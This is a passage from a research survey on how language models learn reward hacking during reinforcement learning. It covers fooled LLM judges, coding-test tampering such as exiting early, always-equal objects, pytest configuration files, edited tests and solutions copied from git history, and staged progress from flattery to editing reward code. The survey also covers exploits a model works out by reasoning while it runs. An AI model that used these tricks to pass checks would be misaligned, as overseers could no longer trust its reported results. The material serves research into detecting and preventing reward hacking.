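Three control runs without planted patterns used the judge that was easiest to fool, and none led to exploitation within 300 steps. At the measured rate, the model would have produced only about eight exploits in that time. The controls therefore show that 300 steps were too few for this model, not that gradient descent can't find these exploits.

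Longer, larger-scale training did find them. The estimated wait corresponds to between 2 and 7 million answers. Huang and colleagues' model, trained on 8,192 answers per iteration, had produced about 3.7 million when its reward rose sharply, and nobody had planted an exploit. The match with the estimate may be a coincidence, because their model was larger and their setup different. Zhao and colleagues' model collapsed after at most 120,000 answers, which suggests that it wrote openers like "Thought process:" much more often from the start.

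These waiting times all apply to exploits that a model can complete in a single action. An exploit that needed two independent actions, each as rare as these patterns, would appear about once in 85 million answers. At 256 answers per training step, that is once every 330,000 steps, and training would probably need to reinforce it many times. The researchers also planted complete exploits in the model, so the experiment can't show whether training would assemble one from separate parts. Larger models might be able to do this, or might find patterns that the researchers' detectors miss.

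### Exploits that spread along with good answers

Many exploits can be added to honest work, unlike an answer that consists only of "{". In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied such exploits in an environment called CHERRL. One judge scored each answer for quality from 0 to 1. Another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise. Because the researchers had planted the bias themselves, they could track the real quality and the bonus separately.

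The researchers used GRPO to train a four-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and health questions. They used four biases for each kind of task, and reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. They dated its onset to the point where the bonus had clearly inflated the scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

They also measured whether good answers were more likely than bad ones to contain the feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They used an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers and below 1 if it is more common in bad ones. For example, if 20% of good answers and 32% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.53.

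| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Friendly closing remark | 1.02 | step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

Within each kind of task, the onset came later the less the feature went with good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it. The covariance formula for a model that predicts its grader shows how this could work. Suppose a share $p$ of answers has the feature, and their quality score is higher on average by $\Delta$ than that of the other answers. For a weight that makes the feature more common, the slope of the average reward is

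$$p(1-p)\,(0.5 + \Delta).$$

If answers with the feature score 0.1 higher on quality, the factor in brackets is 0.6. If they score 0.2 lower, it is 0.3, and the feature spreads half as fast at first. Even without a bonus, the slope is positive when $\Delta$ is positive. Real progress on a task can therefore make a feature more common before any grader is biased toward it. If the developers then switched to a grader with that bias, the model would already be producing the exploit often enough for training to reinforce it.

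Six runs are weak evidence for this explanation, and the features may also have differed in how common they were at the start. The size of the bonus seemed to matter less than one might expect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for particular words in health answers, and from step 316 to step 262 for the three-part format. This may be partly because group normalization rescales the rewards within each group.

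Wang and colleagues distinguish a bias's discoverability, meaning how soon a model finds it, from its exploitability, meaning how quickly the model's use of it then grows. In five of the six settings where hacking occurred, the exploit spread rapidly after its onset. In the sixth, the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the three-part format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

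Of the exploits in these experiments, the format comes closest to having several parts, because the whole answer had to follow it to earn the bonus. But the model could already produce the format most of the time when asked, so training mainly had to make it do so more often and more reliably.

The two settings without hacking were the three-part format in health answers and the friendly closing remark in instruction-following tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect these features were so unusual for their tasks that the model would have needed much longer training to find them.

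## Tampering with tests in coding tasks

The strings that fooled language-model judges were so rare that researchers had to plant them before a model could learn to exploit them in a short training run. In coding tasks, an exploit may be only a few lines of ordinary code, and some models already write such exploits occasionally before reinforcement learning begins.

Developers usually grade a coding task by running the model's program on test inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct answers. The grader therefore has to run code that the model wrote, often in a folder where the model can create or change files, so the program can interfere with the tests.

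### Ways to pass without solving the task

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models against a grader that ran pytest, a Python testing tool. A wrong program could pass by ending early, returning a special object or adding a configuration file. The table also includes exploits from other coding tasks.

| What the model does | Why the tests pass |
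|---|---|
| Stores the answers to the example inputs | The grader accepts any program that passes the examples |
| Writes its own test function or edits the test file | The grader runs the model's version |
| Ends the program early with a success code | The process stops before any test can fail |
| Returns an object that counts as equal to anything | Every comparison with the correct answer comes out true |
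| Adds a configuration file that changes the test report | pytest loads the file and lists failures as passes |
| Copies the solution from the project's version history | The copied code is correct |

Ending the program early takes a single line of code. After training, Gemma-3-12B, one of Hu and colleagues' models, usually wrote only that line in the body of its solution.

Each of these exploits can earn the full reward the first time a model samples it. A program that ends early passes every test at once, so it earns the reward even when the grader rewards only a perfect score.

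Weaker versions of an exploit can also earn reward. In one loophole that Deng and colleagues studied for SimHack, the prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show its code. If the model writes its own `run_tests()`, the grader runs it. Code that compiles earns a reward of 0.5, and passing either the real tests or the model's own earns another 3.

Suppose a model's program is right on 60% of inputs. It would almost never pass the real tests, which typically include dozens of cases. If the model writes its own independent checks, the program passes all of them about 8% of the time with five checks, 22% with three, and 60% with one. With no checks, it always passes. Each check the model leaves out raises the average reward, so a gradually improving path leads from a few genuine checks to a function that tests nothing.

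A failed honest attempt can also contain most of what an exploit needs. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as a small programming project. One file contains some numbers and a target, and the model has to add an expression that reaches the target using each number once. A second file checks the expression. The model returns both files, so it can change either.

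In one example, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. A small model tried several sums, got no closer than 29, and ended with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175. It then changed one number in the file, the target, to 175, so the test passed and the wrong answer earned full reward.

### Exploits that models find during training

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reported that its reasoning models tampered with tests during training. According to a summary by Khalifa and colleagues, o3-mini had access to the program and the test files, and it first learned blatant hacks, such as rewriting the grading script and overriding the functions that checked its work.

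Hacks that override the grader can spread quickly because the same few lines work on every task with the same kind of grader. Each time such a hack earns a reward, training strengthens a behavior that would also succeed on those other tasks, whereas a stored answer is useful only for its own problem.

*Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a method for training AI agents, reports similar exploits in early experiments. Models retrieved solutions from a project's version history or copied them from leftover build files. In one case the model used `git show`, a standard command for viewing past changes. Programmers often look through a project's history, so a model that imitates them may sample this exploit in the course of normal work. The developers removed the leaked solutions. They also isolated and restored the protected test files so that changes to them couldn't affect the score.

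Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce hacking so readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers had more trouble than they expected getting models to hack these problems, and they suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a propensity to hack from one problem to another.

Yet in *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen 3 model learned to overwrite its tests within about 100 steps. The results may differ because a single trick worked on all the problems there. If each of EleutherAI's 26 exploits works on only some problems, training would reinforce each one less often.

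### Supplying the idea before training

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen an exploit that a model has never tried. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by telling models about the exploits first. The researchers used coding environments from Anthropic's training and three exploits: ending the program early, the always-equal object and the pytest configuration file.

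The researchers gave the models information about the exploits in two ways. In one version, the prompt described the exploits during reinforcement learning. In the other, the model first trained on synthetic documents that mentioned them, in some cases mixed with 99 times as much ordinary text. In both versions, the models learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Because the models had this information, the study is evidence that training amplifies a known exploit, but it provides little evidence about whether training would have found an unknown one.

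*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. After training on about 70,000 synthetic documents, the models mentioned the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before.

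Their behavior changed much less. When the prompt didn't describe the exploits, the original models never hacked the coding tasks, and the models that had trained on the documents did so extremely rarely. That small difference was enough for some of them:

| How the model learned of the exploits | Two Olmo models after reinforcement learning | Two GPT-OSS models after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
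| Documents only | Hacked in all four runs | Hacked in none of four runs |
| Prompt only, with a request not to hack | Hacked in most settings | Hacked in most settings |
| Documents and prompt | Hacked | Hacked |

The GPT-OSS models learned the exploits when the prompt described them, so they were able to carry them out. After training on documents alone, they probably tried the exploits too rarely for reinforcement learning to reinforce them. OpenAI had already trained these models as assistants, whereas the Olmo models in that version had not been, which may explain part of the difference.

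Hu and colleagues used the same two methods with four other models and difficult programming-contest problems. All four learned to hack after training on documents, even though the prompt during reinforcement learning didn't mention hacking. They settled on different exploits. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the program early, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added the configuration file. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B took longer to start ending programs early and did so less often.

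The same grader can therefore lead different models to different exploits, perhaps because each model starts out more likely to write some exploits than others.

When the prompt described the exploits, the share of programs that passed the tests rose during training, while the share that solved the problem stayed near zero. Some prompts added that hacking was undesirable, or that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do it. These warnings delayed and somewhat reduced hacking but did not prevent it. The prompts still explained how the exploits worked, and using one still earned the reward.

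Hacking can become frequent within a few training steps if earlier training has taught a model the exploit and honest solutions can't pass. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so a correct program would fail. When the model had first been trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents, it was hacking in nearly every run by step 10 to 15. Models without that earlier training learned to hack more slowly and less reliably.

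But the documents also presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws in training environments, so this experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about an exploit from the effect of approving of it.

### How a few hacking examples change later training

A model can also learn an exploit from examples that developers collect for another purpose. Khalifa and colleagues had o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, solve the arithmetic puzzles to provide training examples for smaller models. They kept only the solutions that passed the test, which is common practice. Sometimes o4-mini had cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and the filter kept those solutions too. About 190 of the 15,599 remaining examples (1.2%) were hacks.

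They first trained eight small models with reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at solving the puzzles, although a hack would have earned the same reward.

The researchers then took the models that hadn't hacked, fine-tuned them on o4-mini's examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models began with hacking rates close to zero. The rate peaked at 80% to 90% during training in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked.

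In a further run, the researchers removed the 190 hacks and changed nothing else. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then almost never hacked during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. With the hacks left in, it cheated on 96% of puzzles in the final test. The grader accepted this exploit every time, so gradient descent always had a path to it, but the model almost never tried it without the examples.

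The examples also affected which exploit the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the checking function with one that accepts everything, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its exploit by itself, left the checking function alone and changed the target every time it hacked.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking began latest at 5%. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three percentages, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on the original examples. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the 190 in the original set, so the share of hacks seems to matter more than their number.

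More surprisingly, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19% of the time if it was first trained on examples of which 5% were hacks. This is likely because the other 95% taught it to solve more puzzles honestly, which made the exploit less of an advantage.

### When hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues studied how long training takes to amplify an exploit that a model already tries occasionally. They collected 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights, covering 33 combinations of settings and more than 19 million rollouts. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

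Most runs used the loophole that lets the model write its own `run_tests()`. In the other 20 runs, the grader also accepted any program that passed the examples in the prompt, and the prompt asked for the simplest possible code. One model's program for a grid-coloring problem returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for all other sizes.

Deng and colleagues counted a program as a hack only if it passed all the visible examples and none of the hidden tests. At first, incorrect programs that happened to fit the examples were more common than programs that clearly stored the answers, but the latter eventually dominated training.

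A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. Even with the same starting model, the onset depended heavily on how the researchers trained it:

- **More rollouts per problem brought the onset forward.** If a model hacks in one attempt in a thousand, a group of 16 rollouts contains a hack 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 does so 6.2% of the time. When a hack is the only success in its group, its advantage is also about twice as large in the bigger group.
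- **Starting with the easy problems also brought it forward.** Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until later, when the model has few correct solutions to compete with its hacks.
- **Learning rate mattered as well.** At a lower rate, a rare behavior takes longer to spread.

Chance mattered too, since repeating a run with the same settings could give a quite different onset.

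To predict the onset without a full training run, Deng and colleagues built a simulator. For every problem, it tracks the probability that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. With $S_t$ for these probabilities at step $t$ and $B_t$ for the outcomes in the current batch, the update has the form

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The first term strengthens or weakens what the model already does, and the second adds new tendencies. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The actual simulator applies this kind of update to the logarithms of the odds.

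The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the larger model's onset under eight combinations of settings. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, while using five real runs to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the eight combinations well, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 is perfect).

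One of the eight may have been an easy case. At the lower learning rate, the predicted and observed medians matched exactly, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts before training ended. Without that case, the average error would be about 12.9%.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to select four problem orders that it predicted would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The loophole and the problems were the same, so reordering the problems can delay an exploit without closing off the path to it.

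### Why a higher starting rate need not mean an earlier onset

Deng and colleagues compared starting rates across different models and training settings, which may be why their results seem to conflict with those of Lyu and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues could predict which loophole a model would exploit first from each loophole's exposure, meaning how often the model produces it multiplied by how often the grader accepts it. They ranked loopholes within a single run, where the model, problems and learning rate were the same for all of them.

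The biggest difference between runs may be how often the model succeeds honestly. Suppose a hack always earns the full reward. One model hacks in 1% of attempts and solves each problem honestly 70% of the time. Another hacks in 0.3% of attempts and solves each problem honestly 5% of the time. In groups of 16 rollouts, a hack has an average advantage of about 0.6 for the first model and 3 for the second. Multiplying these by the initial hacking rates gives 0.006 and 0.009, so training initially pushes the second model toward hacking about one and a half times as strongly.

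The same effect protected the models that Lyu and colleagues trained on easy problems. When the researchers adjusted their score for this effect, it ranked an exploited loophole above an unexploited one 99.3% of the time, up from 97.4% for exposure alone.

Deng and colleagues' starting rate also differs slightly from exposure, because it includes outputs that gain nothing from the loophole. These are failed attempts to cheat and programs that solve the problem but come with a useless test function.

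Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports both patterns in a simpler setting. The company trained a model with one billion weights to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. With the settings otherwise the same, rarer words took longer to spread:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word at the start | Steps until half of the stories had it |
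|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

These percentages would fit a sample of 640 stories. The lowest would then reflect a single story containing "Tuesday", so the lowest rates are rough. At step 100, the word appeared in 47.7% of stories, and its rate was still rising.

Prime Intellect then rewarded the word "silver" in every run and varied a writing task that also earned reward. When the model earned the writing reward only if it met every requirement, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps. When each requirement earned partial credit, the model could steadily improve at the task, and "silver" took longer to reach half of the texts: 58 steps with the full set of requirements and 77 with an easier set. Partial credit for honest work can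 therefore slow the spread of an exploit.

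## Exploits learned in stages, from flattery to reward tampering

In most of the coding experiments, training rewarded the same exploit the researchers later measured. But rewarding an easy exploit might also make a harder one more likely. A model could then learn, in stages, an exploit it would almost never have tried at the start.

Suppose a model would try some exploit once in a billion attempts, far too rarely for training to reinforce it. Suppose it also tries an easier exploit once in a thousand attempts. Once it learns that one, it tries a second easier exploit once in a thousand attempts, and once it learns the second, it tries the hard exploit just as often. The model then needs about 3,000 attempts on average to sample all three, plus the training needed to learn the first two.

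### From flattery to editing the reward

Denison and colleagues tested this idea in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) with a sequence of five tasks that a model could game. The first allowed political flattery, and the second allowed flattery in a task with tools. In the next two, the model could make a checklist of unfinished work look complete. In the last, it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues recount in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) that models trained on such a sequence could go on to tamper with their reward.

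Training never included the last task, so no update directly reinforced tampering. If tampering became more common, it must be because the updates for earlier exploits also affected it. Suppose those updates raise the log odds of tampering by $\Delta$. Its probability then changes from $p$ to $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\Delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $\Delta$ is 7, a one-in-a-million behavior becomes about one in 900, common enough that further training could reinforce it, but a one-in-a-billion behavior becomes only about one in a million, and researchers would probably never see it.

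McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated the design with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, replacing political flattery with philosophical flattery. At each stage, they fine-tuned the model on its own high-reward attempts before moving to the next task. They ran the sequence three times, and the model never tampered with its reward. Two of the runs ended after the second task because the model had too few successes on the third to train on. Stages therefore don't help if one of them is still too large a step.

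The researchers then collected attempts differently, letting the model see its reward, reflect on what had gone wrong and try again, up to five attempts in total. With the same budget of output text, the model now tampered with its reward in two of three runs, though very rarely, when tested with a single attempt and no chance to reflect. Reflection without the staged training never led to tampering, so the earlier stages seem to have mattered.

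With only three runs per method, the evidence that the methods differ is weak. If two of the six runs would have produced tampering under either method, both would fall in the reflection group by chance one time in five. The tasks also gave the model no honest way to earn a high reward, so the exploits had less competition than usual.

### How close this comes to the digital-organism control

Digital organisms evolved EQU only when simpler functions also earned rewards. EQU itself always earned a reward, but the models never earned one for tampering during training. The staged experiment therefore tests whether learning earlier exploits makes a later one more common before it is rewarded. A closer counterpart to the EQU experiment would reward tampering in two groups of models, only one of which had first learned the easier exploits.

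The contribution of the earlier stages is also less clear than it was for EQU, which reused instructions from the simpler functions. Editing a checklist could similarly teach a model to change files that affect its reward, but flattery and tampering have little in common beyond a willingness to do whatever earns approval.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the organism experiment. The researchers built 72 simulated sets of regulations. 32 were based on real rules, without the amendments that had closed known loopholes, 20 had planted loopholes, and 20 moved those same planted loopholes to fictional worlds. A model proposed plans, and a simulator scored the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, and later plans that broke the rule earned nothing.

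Models trained directly on the planted loopholes found about 52% of them. The best checkpoint of a model trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more, although it had never earned a reward for exploiting the planted ones. Learning other exploits first seemed to help more than direct training.

However, direct training was a weak baseline. The researchers found about 61% of the loopholes in the fictional regulations by sampling many plans from an untrained model. The comparison also used the best of several checkpoints, and the real regulations offered more variety to learn from.

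In longer runs on five of the real regulations, the model kept finding new loopholes for 100 rounds, but its best scores mostly came early. Many later plans adapted an old loophole to comply with the wording of the new rules. A growing list of exploits therefore does not necessarily show progress toward harder ones.

### Understanding the grader before exploiting it

In an earlier stage, a model might learn how its grader works without exploiting it, and only later use that knowledge to cheat. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such a stage in models trained on programming-contest problems. The incomplete tests that determined the reward allowed the three exploits from Anthropic's production study: ending the program early, the always-equal object and the pytest configuration file. The researchers used a complete set of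 tests to check which programs really worked.

They called the ability they were looking for PRIME, after the paper's title, and divided it into three parts:

- judging whether a solution is correct
- predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it
- explaining how it could pass despite being wrong

They asked each checkpoint about a fixed set of solutions, and two other language models rated its replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of cheating solutions for which the checkpoint's replies scored at least 4 on all three parts.

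In the main model, which had 14 billion weights, the three parts passed the researchers' threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking, in at least 25% of attempts, began at about step 164. The score also helped predict later hacking. Checkpoints that had a high score but hacked in under 5% of attempts were hacking in 37% of attempts 20 steps later, compared with only 25% for checkpoints that had a low score but already hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts.

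This order doesn't prove that each stage made the next one possible. In one example, the model used an exploit before identifying it as one. At step 40, it already used an always-equal object and treated this as a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it.

The understanding does seem to contribute to hacking once it exists. When Beigi and colleagues removed the corresponding patterns from the model's internal activity, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy in a setting without the flawed tests hardly changed.

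At about step 180, when the model was hacking in 40% of attempts, the researchers made several copies of it and continued training each with a different reward:

| Reward after step 180 | Hacking afterward |
|---|---|
| Flawed tests, only the always-equal object still works | 61% of attempts used it after 60 steps |
| Flawed tests, only the configuration file still works | 54% used it after 60 steps |
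| Flawed tests, only ending early still works | 49% used it after 60 steps |
| Complete tests | Fell to 6% within 20 steps, then to 3% |
| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the original flawed tests | Back to 25% within 22 steps |
| Random numbers | 4% to 7% |

When only one exploit still worked, it made up 85% to 91% of all hacks. The model became better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit more often. But all three exploits had been available for the first 180 steps, so the model had probably tried each one. These results show that training can redirect a model to another exploit it has already learned, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked one judge loophole at a time, but they don't show that the model can find a new one.

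The return of hacking is also hard to interpret. While the model trained on complete tests, hacking nearly disappeared, but the PRIME score stayed above 0.7. Hacking then returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Beigi and colleagues consider the score consistent with this quick return.

The 3% of attempts that still hacked might explain why the hacking rate rose faster the second time. In the growth model used for judge loopholes, the time a hacking rate takes to rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is proportional to $1/p_0 - 1/p_1$. If going from 3% to 25% takes 22 steps, reaching 25% in 164 steps requires a starting rate of about 0.45%. If the original model hacked about that often before training, the higher starting rate the second time would account for the whole difference in steps.

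A model can also understand an exploit without using it much. Among the models with 7 or 8 billion weights, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 had the highest PRIME score but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models.

### Whether honest practice prepares an exploit

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a less direct sequence in two small models that could rewrite the function used to test their code. In about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included genuine checks, which their own programs then failed. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that checked nothing. Both models followed this pattern in all five runs.

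A fairly capable model can gain steadily by leaving out checks one at a time, but a weak one gains almost nothing until few are left. If the weak model's program is right on 5% of inputs, it passes three independent checks once in 8,000 attempts and a single check once in 20.

Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase prepared the models for the better exploit by teaching them what an acceptable program looks like. But when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the models returned to hacking sooner. If honest practice had been the main preparation, less of it should have delayed the return. The limit also reduced competition from honest solutions, though, so it could have hidden a smaller benefit of practice. A simpler explanation is that the models occasionally wrote empty tests from the start, and the habit spread because honest attempts earned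 so little reward.

### Does one exploit make a different one more common?

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether models that learned one exploit would also use a different one. They trained models on arithmetic puzzles in which the models could override the checker, then gave them ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated, mostly by storing the expected answers, rose from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit graders.

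The models getting worse at honest programming could also have raised the share of cheating solutions, but on its own this would explain the rise from 4% to 41% only if the number of honest solutions fell by about 94%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, penalizing hacks during the puzzle training reduced later cheating from 38% to as little as 15%, so learning to hack the puzzles probably caused much of the transfer.

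In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to exploit a reward for flattery raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%, although the model was also learning to evade a detector.

Other experiments found weaker or less regular transfer. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for hacking coding tasks. The model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. It rose only slightly on a second such set, based on repairs to existing software, and on a collection of short tasks with exploitable grading rules.

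*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on reward hacks also changed how they acted in a simulated environment. But one model exploited that environment more after training on data that was 50% hacks than after training on hacks alone.

### A general habit or a higher rate of old behavior

Training may have built a general habit of looking for gaps between what a grader checks and what the task requires, or it may only have made particular behaviors and similar ones more common. The transfer from overriding a checker to storing answers favors a general habit, since the two exploits require different code. The narrower explanation better fits the uneven transfer in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment and the PRIME experiments, which involved no new exploits.

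In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model follows its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one coding style while another authority, such as the developer, prefers a different one. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then measured the difference between the two copies' coding styles. A model that had only learned a few tricks for passing tests would be unlikely to change its style to match the grader's preference.

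Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack increased this difference from 33 to 86 percentage points on one coding style. The effect was much smaller in a second model, Kimi K2.5. This is good evidence that training can strengthen something broader than a single exploit. But gpt-oss-120b already followed the grader to some extent before that training, so the training may have made an existing general tendency more common. Following a grader's known preferences also doesn't require skill at finding its flaws.

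A more direct experiment would give every training task a different flaw in its grader, so that no single trick was worth repeating. The researchers would invent the flaws, to make sure that the model had not read about them before, and describe the graders in files that it could open. They would train three groups of copies on the same tasks:

1. with a different flaw open in each task
2. with the same flaw open in every task
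3. with all flaws closed

They would then test all the copies on new graders with unfamiliar flaws, without rewarding them. If training builds a general habit, the first group should exploit the new flaws more often than the third, even when this requires quite different actions from those rewarded in training. If training only strengthens particular behaviors, the groups should differ only on flaws that resemble the old ones. The second group would show whether a single exploit is enough to create the habit. Liu and colleagues' regulations already contain many different loopholes, but their experiment had no group that trained on the same regulations with the loopholes closed.

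Such a test would need many attempts. If a model never exploits a flaw in $n$ attempts, its true exploit rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 attempts.

The researchers would finally reward the new exploits in all three groups and compare when each group starts to learn them, to test whether the earlier exploits work as stepping stones. They would also need copies that had no earlier exploit training but started out using the new exploits equally often, for instance after seeing a few examples. If those copies learned the new exploits just as quickly, the earlier training would have helped only by raising the starting rate.

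## Exploits found by reasoning at run time

In the staged experiments, training changed a model's weights between one exploit and the next. But a model can also go through several stages within a single attempt, while its weights stay the same. Many current language models reason in writing before they answer, and those with tools can also open files, run code and read the results. If a model works out a multi-step exploit this way, gradient descent only has to reinforce the successful attempt, rather than build the exploit through small changes to the weights.

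### How a discovery becomes a habit

During training, this could happen as follows:

1. Earlier training teaches the model general skills, such as reading code and fixing errors, because they help with ordinary tasks.
2. On a new task, the model inspects its surroundings and notices a flaw in how the grader works.
3. The model plans a way to use the flaw, tries it, and corrects the plan when something goes wrong.
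4. The grader accepts the result and gives a reward.
5. The update makes every step of that attempt more likely, including the decision to inspect the grader.
6. In later attempts, the model searches for flaws more often, or skips the search and uses the exploit immediately.

The first step has its own gradually improving path. Steps 2 and 3 happen while the weights are fixed, so they don't need a path through the weights, but the model does need information to guide its search. Suppose an exploit has three parts, each with ten possible versions, and earns a reward only if all three are right. A model that guesses all three at once succeeds once in a thousand tries on average. If an error message reveals the first part that is wrong, the model can work out one part at a time, much as partial credit lets gradient descent improve gradually. It then needs at most 30 tries, which may fit within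 one attempt at the task.

Similarly, a model with 60 labeled examples of a 50-bit parity in its prompt could write a short program that almost always finds the secret positions by Gaussian elimination. Gradient descent may need millions of examples to find them.

The last three steps are ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose a model inspects the grader in 5% of attempts, finds a flaw in 10% of those, and uses half of the flaws it finds, so that it exploits the grader in one attempt out of 400. An update after a success raises all three probabilities, and if each reached 90%, the model would exploit the grader in 73% of attempts. Training might therefore strengthen a habit of searching for flaws as well as one particular exploit.

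McKee-Reid and colleagues came close to running this whole loop on a small scale. Before any fine-tuning, they tested whether reflection alone could uncover exploits. In one task, a model could succeed only by editing a checklist to hide unfinished work. GPT-4o-mini never did so in 10,000 separate attempts, which suggests a true rate below about 0.03%. When it could reflect and try again, it found the exploit in 2% of conversations. Even if every conversation contained ten attempts, that would be 0.2% per attempt, more than six times the 0.03% limit. With reflection, the rate reached 97% in more capable models.

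In the staged experiments, the models that occasionally tampered with their reward had been fine-tuned on exploits found through reflection, so discoveries made at run time changed their later behavior.

### Parity with written steps

Learning theorists have studied a formal counterpart of this route. Writing down intermediate results can turn a task with no partial credit into a series of easy ones. If the secret positions of a parity are 1, 2 and 3, a model can write

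$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_2 = s_1x_2, \qquad s_3 = s_2x_3,$$

where $s_3$ is the answer. Each result depends on the previous one and a single new bit. With 50 bits, a learner that sees the correct value of each $s$ has to choose among at most 50 positions at a time, instead of among 19,600 sets of three. But if the learner sees only the final answer, it has no indication of what $s_1$ and $s_2$ should be.

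Several results therefore assume that someone supplies the steps. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) proved that when every training sequence contains the correct partial results, a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity from a number of examples that grows almost linearly with the number of bits. Without the partial results, and with limits on memory and on passes through the data, the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of secret positions. The network could represent the answer without written steps, so the difficulty is in learning it.

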